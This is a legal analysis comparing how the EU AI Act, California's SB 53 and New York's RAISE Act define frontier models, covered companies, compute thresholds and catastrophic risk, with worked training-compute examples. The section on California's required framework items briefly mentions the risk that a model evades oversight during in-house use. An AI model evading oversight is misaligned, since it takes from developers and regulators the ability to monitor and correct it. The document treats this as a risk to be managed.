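# Frontier models and catastrophic risk under EU, California and New York law: how the definitions differ and how one safety framework can meet them

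## The three laws and the terms they define

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Three laws now require the companies that build them to set out how they assess and limit severe risks: the European Union's AI Act, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act). Each law defines differently which models it covers, which companies have duties and which harms count, and a company that offers the same model in the EU, California and New York must comply with all three.

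### What a safety framework is

The main document in each regime is a safety framework, in which a developer commits to testing its models for certain dangerous abilities and adding safeguards when the tests find them. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which stronger safeguards become necessary. For example, a company might commit that once a model can give a novice real help towards making a biological weapon, it will not release the model until specified filters and security measures are in place.

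Companies wrote safety frameworks before any law required them. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine American and international texts up to June 2026. It found four duties in all nine: keep a safety framework, publish it in some form, assess risks and mitigate them. One of the nine was a set of voluntary commitments that leading AI companies signed in Seoul in May 2024. California's legislature found that the big developers already published frameworks but that not all of them gave consistent or sufficient information, and it cited this as a reason for SB 53.

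The two state laws also require a large frontier developer (a company with a covered model and more than $500 million in yearly revenue) to comply with the framework it publishes. An attorney general can now sue over statements that used to be promises to the public. This gives a cautious lawyer a reason to promise little, and it is one reason the definitions in a framework deserve as much care as the safeguards.

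California's law lists ten items that the framework must cover, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces in full. The developer must describe its capability thresholds, the safeguards that follow from its assessments, and how it reviews both before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house. A separate item covers in-house use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. The framework must also cover the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could copy and run), the response to serious incidents, and the internal governance that ensures these measures are carried out. The remaining items are the use of outside assessors, the use of national and international standards, and the criteria for updating the framework.

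New York's list, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has the same ten items as California's, in almost the same words. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* calls the two mandates identical. They are identical in substance, but California requires a description of how the developer "approaches" each item, while New York requires a description "in detail" of how the developer "handles" it. A framework meant for both states should follow the New York wording, which also meets California's requirement.

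EU law addresses safety frameworks less directly. The AI Act places its heaviest duties on providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the EU's class of most capable models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, these providers must evaluate their models, including by adversarial testing, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. This list does not name a framework, but signatories to the Code of Practice, a voluntary code for meeting the Act's duties, commit to adopting a "state-of-the-art Safety and Security Framework". The Code calls for a high-level description of existing and planned processes and measures for assessing and mitigating systemic risk. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reads this as covering everything in the Code's second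 to sixth commitments. METR's own framework template draws on both the Code and SB 53, which is some evidence that one document can serve in both the EU and California.

### Why the laws count training compute

All three laws use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, to help determine which models they cover. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single step such as an addition or a multiplication. The legal thresholds count total operations, although CSIS mistakenly explains them in operations per second, which engineers use to measure chip speed. A cluster of chips performing 10^19 operations per second would pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 after about 12 days of training, and the two states' threshold of 10^26 after about 116 days.

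Legislators use compute as a proxy for what a model can do, which is their real concern. A recital of the AI Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, states that thresholds should be strong predictors of a model's generality, its capabilities and the associated systemic risk. Compute is also practical because a company knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, but learns what the model can do only later. SB 53 requires the officials who review its definitions each year to consider whether a developer can tell in advance that the law will cover it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Compute does well on the first two criteria but less well on the third, since the developer usually holds the records.

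Computation also becomes a less accurate proxy for ability over time, because better algorithms and more efficient hardware can produce the same ability from less computation. *Article 51*, which sets the EU threshold, requires the European Commission to amend the figure when such developments make that necessary. The same article lets the Commission designate a model that falls below the threshold.

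### Which European texts bind

A drafter working on EU compliance will consult the AI Act, the Code of Practice and the Commission's guidelines together, but only the Act is binding law.

The Commission released the Code on 10 July 2025. It says the Safety and Security chapter concerns only the small number of providers whose models carry systemic risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes that chapter as the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. The Code is voluntary, but signing it gives a provider a recognised way to show compliance. Article 55(2) of the Act, as reproduced in *General-purpose AI models*, allows providers to rely on a code of practice until a harmonised standard (a formal European technical standard) is published. Providers that comply with the standard will then be presumed to meet the duties it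 covers. A provider that uses neither a code nor a standard must show the Commission that it has other adequate means of complying.

The Commission adopted the guidelines on 18 July 2025 to explain how it interprets key terms of the Act, according to DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). They are not legally binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. But the Commission has announced that it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so a company that departs from them should expect to defend its interpretation.

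The 10^25 figure is in the Act itself, while two other thresholds come from the guidelines. A model that generates language, images or video from text normally counts as general-purpose only above 10^23 FLOP. As a rule of thumb, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute.

### Where each law stands in December 2026

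The EU duties have applied since 2 August 2025 to models that reach the market from that date on. Providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. For the first year, the Commission's AI Office said it would treat signatories of the Code who had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the duties, including through fines. The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 through a package known as the Digital Omnibus, but the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 keeps the 10^25 presumption.

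SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers must register with New York by that date, through a portal the state opened on 10 November, as Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reported. A week later the state's attorney general, Letitia James, announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Registration matters because, under New York State Senate's *Section 1428* (2026), a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file.

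An executive order of December 2025 directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider too burdensome, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) names the California and New York laws as possible prime targets. The order does not itself suspend any state law, so a developer cannot plan on these two being struck down.

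### Which New York text counts

New York has had two versions of the RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first, bill S6953-B, on 19 December 2025, after agreeing with the legislature to change it. In the accompanying memorandum, she objected that the bill placed broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity".

New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) preserves that first text, which defined a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute. A model made by knowledge distillation, in which a developer uses a large model or its outputs to train a smaller one with similar abilities, also counted if its own compute cost more than $5 million. The duties applied to any "large developer", meaning one that had trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on training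 such models, whatever its revenue. Developers had to guard against "critical harm", defined as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The document they had to write was called a "safety and security protocol". The bill also prohibited the release of a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a ban that the version that replaced it does not include.

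Legislators introduced the replacement, S. 8828, on 6 January 2026, and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It repealed the old article and enacted a new one with California's definitions. It dropped the cost tests and the distillation rule and lowered the casualty threshold to more than 50. It also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their former size, so a first violation can cost $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one $3 million instead of $30 million. The new article applies from 1 January 2027, and its definitions are in New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026).

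Many published guides and comparisons still describe the old text. Some were accurate when they appeared, such as Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025), published in July of that year. Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York’s RAISE Act Is Now Law*, still online, describes a duty on "large developers" to publish redacted safety protocols. A guide from the law firm Jones Walker, also still online, lists unauthorised use of a frontier model as a reportable incident, which the current text does not. Legal databases can be outdated too. Counsel Stack's *§ 1424* (2026) gives the old section on scope with an effective date of 19 March 2026, the ninetieth day after the governor's first signature, but section 1424 of the current law covers a different subject. A New York summary that uses the terms "critical harm" or "large developer", or a figure of 100 casualties,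 is almost certainly based on the repealed version.

### The definitions side by side

| | EU AI Act | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model test | Capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, presumed above 10^25 FLOP; or designation by the Commission | Foundation model with training compute above 10^26 operations | Same as California |
| Company test | Provider that places the model on the Union market; no revenue test | Developer of a frontier model; the framework duty starts above $500 million in revenue, affiliates included, in the preceding calendar year | Same as California, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York |
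| Harm test | Systemic risk: significant impact on the Union market through a model's reach or its effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society; no casualty or damage figure | Catastrophic risk: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of a listed kind | Same as California |
| Name of the document | Safety and Security Framework (under the Code of Practice) | Frontier AI framework | Frontier AI framework |

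The California and New York laws are nearly the same, and their remaining differences are mostly administrative. New York allows 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California allows 15 days. New York's law also requires registration, and California's includes whistleblower protections. The laws may diverge further because New York's new oversight office has broad power to make rules, and California's law gives its agency no equivalent power.

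The EU's compute threshold is ten times lower than the states' and has a different legal effect. Passing 10^26 operations makes a foundation model a frontier model under the state laws, while passing 10^25 in the EU is only evidence of capability. A provider may try to rebut that evidence, and the Commission can act without it. The harms also can't be measured on one scale. A developer could handle the two compute thresholds by working to the lower one, but it can't use a casualty figure to determine when an effect on fundamental rights has become a systemic risk. A framework that satisfies California will need few changes for New York, but it will need a second definition of harm for the EU.

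## Which models are covered

A developer can largely determine whether its model is covered by comparing the model's estimated training compute with three thresholds. The EU uses 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP, and California and New York use 10^26. Hard cases arise over what to include in the estimate and when one company builds a model on top of another's.

### The EU's two thresholds

The EU's systemic-risk duties apply only to general-purpose models, so a developer first has to decide whether its model is one. The AI Act defines these as models that display significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. This definition has no numerical threshold. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add one of 10^23 FLOP of training compute for models that generate language (text, code or speech) or produce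 images or video from text. That much compute is typical for a model with a billion parameters, or weights, and a large training set. To support this figure, the Commission lists eight unnamed models with 600 million to 3.8 billion parameters, whose training took between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

This test is only indicative, and it can be wrong in both directions. A model that took 10^24 FLOP to train but can only transcribe speech passes the test, yet the Commission would not treat it as general-purpose, because it does one narrow job. A model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP still counts as general-purpose if, exceptionally, it shows real generality. A chess or weather model trained with 10^24 FLOP fails the test outright, since it generates neither language nor images. These distinctions will rarely matter for a safety framework, because a language model trained with enough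 compute to reach the next threshold will almost always be general-purpose.

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The systemic-risk duties then apply. *Article 52*, on the European Commission's AI Act site, requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that the model will reach it. The Commission expects providers to estimate training compute before the large pre-training run, which builds the model's general abilities, because they have allocated the chips by then. The notice can therefore be due around the start of training, well before there is a model to test. It must give the estimate to two significant figures and explain how the provider arrived at it. A provider whose estimate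 is below the threshold must keep tracking its compute, because later training can bring the total above it.

### Rebuttal and designation

A provider may argue in its notice that its model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risk. Providers usually argue that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones, and support this with benchmark results, or with forecasts of them if training is unfinished. The European Commission also strongly advises providers to include details such as the architecture, the training data and the tools the model will use. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question.

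A provider cannot rely on safeguards to argue that its model poses no systemic risks. In the Commission's view, a model that is safe only because of its mitigations still poses those risks, and the provider must keep managing them. Filing an argument does not suspend the provider's duties, which apply from the moment the model meets the threshold until the Commission informs the provider that it has accepted the argument. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind that decision change substantially.

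The Commission does not tie "the most advanced models" to a fixed level of ability, and it will consider how far a model's compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Rebuttal should therefore get easier for models just above the threshold as frontier models advance. xAI's Grok 4 had the largest training run known to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP used about a fortieth of that, so its provider has a better case now than in 2023, when GPT-4 led the field with an estimated 2.1 × 10^25. The provider would still need the benchmark results, because a well-designed small model can match a much larger one.

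The Commission can also designate a general-purpose model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The criteria in Annex XIII, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, begin with the number of parameters, the training data, the compute and the kinds of input and output. *Recital 111* on the European Commission's site adds the number of business and end users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. The Commission's preliminary view is that autonomy or tool use can be decisive for models that power AI agents, so a modestly sized model built for agent work is a plausible candidate for designation.

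The duties of a designated model's provider begin when the Commission informs it of the decision. After six months, the provider can ask for a reassessment if it has new and detailed reasons. The Commission can also designate a model that crossed the 10^25 threshold without its provider giving notice. In that case, the duties apply retroactively from when the model crossed the threshold, and the provider may be fined. Article 52(6), as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it current.

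### The states' single threshold

Under New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a frontier model is a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". A foundation model is one trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. California's law uses the same test.

Neither state lets a developer rebut the classification or an official designate a model below the threshold. A model trained with 1.1 × 10^26 operations is therefore a frontier model even if it performs poorly, and one trained with 9 × 10^25 is not, even if it leads every benchmark. As in the EU, planned compute counts as well as final compute, because a person who has begun training a model and "intends to use" enough compute is already a frontier developer.

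The AI Act's threshold counts floating-point operations, and the Commission wants all of them counted equally, whatever their numerical precision. The state laws also count integer operations (arithmetic on whole numbers), which some chips can do faster. This difference could matter for a model near a threshold. A developer that counts every arithmetic operation, whatever the format, has a figure it can use under all three laws.

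### What goes into the count

For the 10^25 threshold, the Commission generally asks providers to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. For the 10^23 test, it asks them to count only the compute that directly updates the model's parameters. The state texts cover the subject in one sentence, under which the total "shall include" the original training run and whatever compute the developer later spends on reinforcement learning, fine-tuning or other "material modifications" to an earlier foundation model. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specific set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers and the training process rewards the better ones.

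| Use of compute | EU guidelines, for the 10^25 threshold | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Counted | Counted |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counted | Counted |
| Generating synthetic training data | Counted, including discarded samples, unless the data are publicly accessible | Silent |
| Earlier training of weights that the developer merges or builds on | Counted | Counted for a modified foundation model; silent on merging |
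| Training a parent model for distillation | Not counted | Silent |
| Training reward models and other auxiliary models | Not counted | Silent |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | Not counted | Silent |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments | Not counted | Silent |
| Permitted error in the estimate | 30% | Silent |

The state list begins with "include", so it is open-ended and a court could add to it. A court would have little reason to add most of the items the Commission excludes. Evaluations and abandoned experiments are not training of the model in any ordinary sense. The case for adding synthetic data is stronger, since a developer that generates its own training text uses that compute for the sake of the model. The safest course is to use the EU count for all three laws. A developer whose EU count is close to 10^26 should also work out how much its reward models would add.

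The guidelines do not separately mention the compute used to generate a model's answers during reinforcement learning. That compute fits the general rule because the model improves by learning from those answers. It also resembles the compute used to generate synthetic data that is later discarded, which the Commission wants counted. It can be large for models trained to reason at length, and a developer that counts only parameter updates could miss it.

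Successive versions of a model share one running total of training compute. The Commission treats a model as starting with its large pre-training run and including everything the provider later does to it, before or after release. Under its approach, a new pre-training run starts a new model. The state laws have much the same effect because they add the compute for later modifications to that of the original run, but they don't define when a version becomes a new model. A developer can therefore cross a threshold through small updates. If a model launches at 9.5 × 10^25 operations and each update adds 2 × 10^24 operations of reinforcement learning, the third update brings the total to 1.01 × 10^26 and makes the model a frontier model.

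Distilled models are harder to classify. The Commission lets a developer leave out the compute used to train the parent model, although the developer should count the compute the parent used to generate non-public training data. But the Commission also treats a provider's later work on a model as part of the same model, because techniques such as distillation make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. DLA Piper concludes that a smaller variant remains a general-purpose model if the larger one behind it met the test. By the same logic, a company's distilled version of its own systemic-risk model would keep the parent's classification, regardless of its own compute. The exclusion would then matter mainly when one company distils another's model. New York no longer has a rule for distilled models.

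### Working out the number

The Commission accepts any estimation method that the provider believes is accurate within 30%, as long as the provider documents its assumptions. It describes two methods. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips, the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they actually achieve. One of the Commission's examples uses 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. At a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second and 50% utilisation, that comes to about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. On the same assumptions, a developer would reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP after 5.6 million chip-hours. Reaching the states' threshold of 10^26 would take 56 million chip-hours, or about 23 days on 100,000 chips.

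The architecture method works from the model's design. For a large language model of the usual transformer type, the approximation is

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens,

where a token is a word or a piece of one. The 6 comes from roughly two operations per parameter when the model makes a prediction and four more when the training algorithm works out how to correct it.

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU threshold but below the California and New York thresholds. Epoch AI puts the training compute of Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, a model of about this size, at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Training a model with 1 trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which exceeds all three thresholds.

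The 30% margin makes no difference to the smaller model, whose true figure would lie between 2.5 and 4.7 × 10^25. For the larger one, the range is 8.4 × 10^25 to 1.56 × 10^26, so it might fall short of the state threshold. In the EU, the margin sets how accurate an estimate must be but does not move the threshold. If a provider estimates 8 × 10^24 for a model that really took 1.04 × 10^25, the estimate is acceptable but the model is still above the threshold. The state texts allow no margin of error. A developer with an uncertainty of 30% should plan to be covered once its estimate passes about 7.7 × 10^25, because the true figure could then be above 10^26.

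The formula holds only for dense models, which use every parameter on every token. Many large models are instead mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters on each token, so a model's advertised size is a poor guide to whether it is covered. If the trillion-parameter model used 100 billion parameters per token, its compute would be 1.2 × 10^25, a tenth of the dense figure, and the state laws would not cover it.

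The formula also leaves out synthetic data. Suppose a developer uses 8.5 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model, and some of the training data came from an older trillion-parameter model, which generated 10 trillion tokens, of which the developer kept one trillion. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so generating the text took another 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Under the Commission's rule all of this counts, including the compute for the nine trillion discarded tokens, which brings the total to 1.05 × 10^26. The new model is far above the EU threshold with or without the synthetic data. In California and New York, whether it is a frontier model depends on whether the compute used to generate the data counts, which the texts leave open.

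### Models built on another company's model

In the EU, a company that modifies another company's model becomes its provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, the Commission treats a modification as significant if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. This rule does not apply to the original provider, whose later work always counts as part of the same model. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the provider's interface, it may be unclear which of them modified it, and the Commission considers control of the weights an important factor.

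A company that adds 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to someone else's 3 × 10^25 FLOP model has used 40% of the original compute, so it becomes a provider under EU law. Because the original was a systemic-risk model, the Commission presumes that the modified one is too. The company must notify the Commission and take on the systemic-risk duties. Neither state's law applies, because the total is only 4.2 × 10^25 FLOP even when the original training is included.

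Another company uses 2 × 10^25 operations to modify a model trained with 9 × 10^25. This modification is larger, but it is only 22% of the original compute, so the company does not become a provider under the one-third rule. The original provider keeps its duties for the original model. The combined total, however, is 1.1 × 10^26, which is above the state threshold.

The company can rely on the 22% figure only if it knows or can estimate the original model's training compute. Otherwise, the Commission replaces the one-third test with a fixed threshold. For a systemic-risk model, that threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. The company's 2 × 10^25 FLOP is six times that, so the same modification would make the company a provider. Anyone planning a large modification should ask the original developer for the training compute, or find the parameter and token counts needed to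 estimate it.

Whether the state laws apply to this company depends on how one reads two definitions together. The definition of a frontier model counts the original training run and does not require the same developer to have carried it out, so the modified model appears to be a frontier model. But the duties fall on frontier developers. A frontier developer is a person who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to meet the threshold.

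On a narrow reading, only the company's own compute counts towards that requirement. It used 2 × 10^25 operations, so it is not a frontier developer. The company that trained the original model isn't one either, if 9 × 10^25 was its largest run, so nobody has duties for the resulting frontier model. On a broad reading, the requirement incorporates the whole definition of a frontier model, including the rule that the original run counts. The company's total is then 1.1 × 10^26, which makes it a frontier developer.

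The narrow reading fits the words better. If another company's training counted, everyone who trained a frontier model would meet the requirement automatically, and the clause about what the person "has used" would add nothing. Under the broad reading, a hobbyist who fine-tuned a freely available model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations on a single computer could also become a frontier developer, and would owe the state a transparency report and notice of safety incidents. The argument for the broad reading is that the narrow one would let a company build a frontier model without being covered, by starting from a model just under the compute threshold. A small company has good grounds to rely on the narrow reading, and should keep a record of its calculation. A large one risks penalties if it guesses wrong, and would do better to assume that it is covered. A company that had also trained the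 original model would be a frontier developer on either reading.

The EU rules can leave a similar gap. If a company adds 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP of training to another company's 8 × 10^24 FLOP model, the total passes 10^25, but the modification uses less than a third of the original's compute and the original was never a systemic-risk model. The Commission has two ways to close this gap that the states lack. It could treat the modifier as a provider anyway, because the one-third rule is only indicative, or it could designate the model as one with systemic risk.

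### How many models are above each line

No exact count exists because many developers do not publish their training compute. Epoch AI lists 33 models that it estimates at 10^25 FLOP or more, and 22 that it cannot rule out. The newest entries date from mid-2025, so as of December 2026 the list is a minimum. Only two of the 33 have estimates above 10^26 FLOP: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26 (plausible range 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26). Grok 4 has since been estimated above 10^26 as well.

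Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (May 2025) extrapolates existing trends to project about 30 notable models above the state threshold of 10^26 by the start of 2027, with 10 in a conservative scenario and 80 in an aggressive one. Its central projection for 2030 is over 200. Epoch AI counts a base model and its later versions as one, much as the Commission does for a single provider. In 2025, at least 324 models were likely already above the EU's lower threshold of 10^23.

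An outsider assessing a company's framework often can't tell whether a model near a threshold is covered. When developers disclose too little, Epoch AI estimates training compute from benchmark scores. In tests on models with known compute, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 used 6.4 × 10^25 operations, so with an error of that size, the true figure could be above or below the 10^26 threshold in the California and New York laws.

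### Whether compute is a good proxy for danger

As training becomes more efficient, a fixed compute threshold starts to miss models as capable as those it once covered. More compute also does not guarantee more ability. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reported that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. If a threshold falls between models of similar ability, it separates them by how efficiently they were trained. The plausible range for Claude Opus 4's training compute extends both above and below the California and New York threshold.

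Distillation makes the problem worse, because it can give a small model much of a large one's ability without another large training run. The thresholds also exclude compute used after release, even though reasoning models get better results by using more of it on each question.

Specialised scientific models are a different kind of gap. ESM3, a model for designing proteins, took about 10^24 FLOP to train, which is a tenth of the EU's systemic-risk threshold and a hundredth of the states'. Epoch AI found no biology model at 10^25. Some of these models could be relevant to biological weapons, one of the main dangers that safety frameworks address. But a lower threshold would not bring ESM3 under these laws. It already exceeds 10^23 FLOP and still does not look like a general-purpose model, because it produces proteins and not language or images. The states' foundation-model test also requires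 generality. The Commission's power to designate models would not help either, since it covers only general-purpose models. To cover biological design tools, legislators would have to write a separate definition.

The main argument for using compute is that a developer knows the figure while it can still plan its tests and security. According to the recital on the EU threshold, people may understand a model's full capabilities better only after its release. The European Commission calls compute "an imperfect proxy" and is looking for alternatives, but considers it the most suitable criterion at present for identifying general-purpose models, partly because providers can estimate it fairly easily. The EU's Joint Research Centre organised a pool of experts whose six reports include one on compute thresholds and another on a framework for categorising general-purpose models (JRC, 2025). *What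 Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo from the American think tank Third Way, treats the technically correct definition as less pressing than a policy that captures the most concerning capabilities without holding back development.

The timing argument is a good reason to use compute to decide who must test a model, but a weak reason to treat models below the threshold as safe. If a law covers a harmless model, the developer has to do some testing and paperwork, but if it misses a dangerous one, that model is outside the law altogether. The EU can correct both errors. It lets developers rebut the classification of models that are weaker than their compute suggests, and it can designate general-purpose models that are stronger. California and New York can't correct either error for individual models. Their higher threshold catches fewer weak models, but a capable model that took 5 × 10^25 FLOP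 to train stays outside both laws unless the threshold changes.

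## Which companies are covered

In California and New York, the duties of a developer whose model passes a compute threshold depend mainly on the developer's revenue. In the EU, they depend on whether the developer has placed the model on the Union market, regardless of revenue.

### The states' two tiers

California and New York both impose some duties on every frontier developer, whatever its size. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. The report can be short. It gives the developer's website and a way to contact it, the model's release date, languages and types of output, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. Developers can include all of this in a system card, which many labs already publish with a new model. Every frontier developer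 must also report critical safety incidents and avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. New York's rules are the same apart from the reporting deadline.

Only a large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. It must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days. Its transparency reports must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. Every three months, it must send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models in-house. A developer can choose another reasonable schedule in California by notifying the Office of Emergency Services, but in New York the state's AI office must agree.

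To register in New York, a privately held large developer must file a statement listing everyone who owns 5% or more of it and renew the statement at least every two years, according to the New York State Senate text. Large developers also share the cost of running the office. The law's penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so a smaller one that fails to report an incident breaks the law, but the attorney general can't seek a penalty under that clause.

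### The $500 million test

A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. An affiliate is any person that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same controlling owner, directly or through intermediaries. Revenue from all of their businesses counts, including those unrelated to AI. Neither state's law limits the figure to revenue earned in the state. Because the test uses gross revenue, a company can be large even if it loses money.

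A start-up that earns $40 million a year owes only the basic duties, even if it has raised $6 billion from investors, spends $2.5 billion a year on AI and trains one of the largest models in the world. Investment does not count as revenue. A 40-person AI subsidiary of a retail group with $20 billion in sales becomes a large frontier developer on the day it starts training a frontier model, even if it has never sold anything, because the group's revenue counts.

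If one of the start-up's investors controls it, that investor's revenue also counts. Neither law defines control. A majority owner clearly has it, but it is less clear whether a cloud company with a 30% stake and a board seat does. A start-up with an investor like that should record why it does not treat the investor as an affiliate.

Under the calendar-year rule, a company's own revenue figure changes only once a year. If the start-up's revenue for 2027 passes $500 million in September, it becomes large on 1 January 2028, and neither text gives it a grace period to write a framework. An acquisition could change its status sooner. If the retail group bought the start-up in June, the natural reading is that the group's revenue from the previous year would count immediately, though the group could argue that the two companies were not affiliates in that year.

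Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* reports a worry that companies will restructure to stay under the $500 million threshold. The simplest way would be to split sales and research into separate companies, but the affiliate rule prevents this from working while one owner controls both. Brookings estimates that the law covers about five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

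The California legislature wanted to avoid burdening "smaller companies behind the frontier". But the revenue test also exempts a company at the frontier from the framework duty if its revenue is low. The legislature accepted that smaller companies' models might one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

### Placing a model on the EU market

The AI Act applies to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. A provider does this when it first makes the model available in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. The European Commission's guidelines give examples, including access through an API (an interface that lets other software use the model), a public download, a cloud service, a chatbot website and a mobile app. A provider based outside the EU must appoint a representative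 in the EU before placing a model on the market.

A company that commissions a model from another company and markets it under its own name is the provider. A developer that uploads its model to a public repository remains the provider, and the repository's host does not become one. The provider for a consortium is usually the coordinator.

A company can also become a provider without dealing with anyone in Europe. Suppose an American developer supplies a model to an American software company, which builds it into a product and sells the product in Germany. The Commission considers that the model is then on the Union market and that the developer is its provider. The developer can avoid this only by excluding distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", including use inside other companies' products, so it needs an explicit term in its contracts or licence. If the software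 company sells the product in Germany anyway, it becomes the provider.

The Act has no revenue floor, so the start-up with $40 million in revenue has the same systemic-risk duties as Google once it offers its model in the EU. The European Commission confirms that the open-source exemptions do not cover models with systemic risk, so releasing the model as open source would not remove these duties.

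The Code of Practice states that signatories that are small and medium-sized enterprises, or somewhat larger "small mid-caps", should have simpler ways to comply, such as exemption from some reporting commitments. They can also ask the AI Office for help with independent evaluation, but they still need a safety framework. A 2026 text from the Council of the EU explains the policy towards small mid-caps on the grounds that they face administrative burdens similar to those of smaller firms.

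The EU usually defines a small or medium-sized enterprise as one with fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover of at most €50 million or a balance sheet of at most €43 million. The start-up could meet this definition despite its $6 billion in funding, provided it had fewer than 250 staff and no large investor held a big enough stake for that investor's own figures to count towards the limits.

### Models used only inside the company

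The state laws expressly cover in-house use, because they define catastrophic risk to include risks from a model's development, storage and use as well as its deployment. A developer needs a transparency report only when it deploys a model, which means making the model available to a third party. The retail subsidiary would therefore need a framework and regular risk summaries, but not a transparency report, for a model that only its own staff use. Sharing the model with other companies in the group might count as deployment, because neither law specifies whether an affiliate is a third party.

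The AI Act has no equivalent provision. The Commission's guidelines treat internal use of a model as placing it on the market if the internal process is essential for providing a product or service to third parties or affects the rights of people in the Union. A bank that uses its own model to decide on loans to EU customers would meet this test. It is less clear whether a lab would meet it by using an unreleased model to help build its next commercial one. The lab could argue that research is only indirectly connected to any product, and the Commission could respond that the product depends on that research.

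*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, gives several arguments for reading the Act to cover internal use. One starts from the Act's rules on AI systems, which are usable products that may contain a model. A company that supplies a system for its own use in the Union puts that system into service. A recital adds that a model counts as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. On this reading, an American lab that gives staff in its Dublin office an in-house coding agent has placed the underlying model on the Union market.

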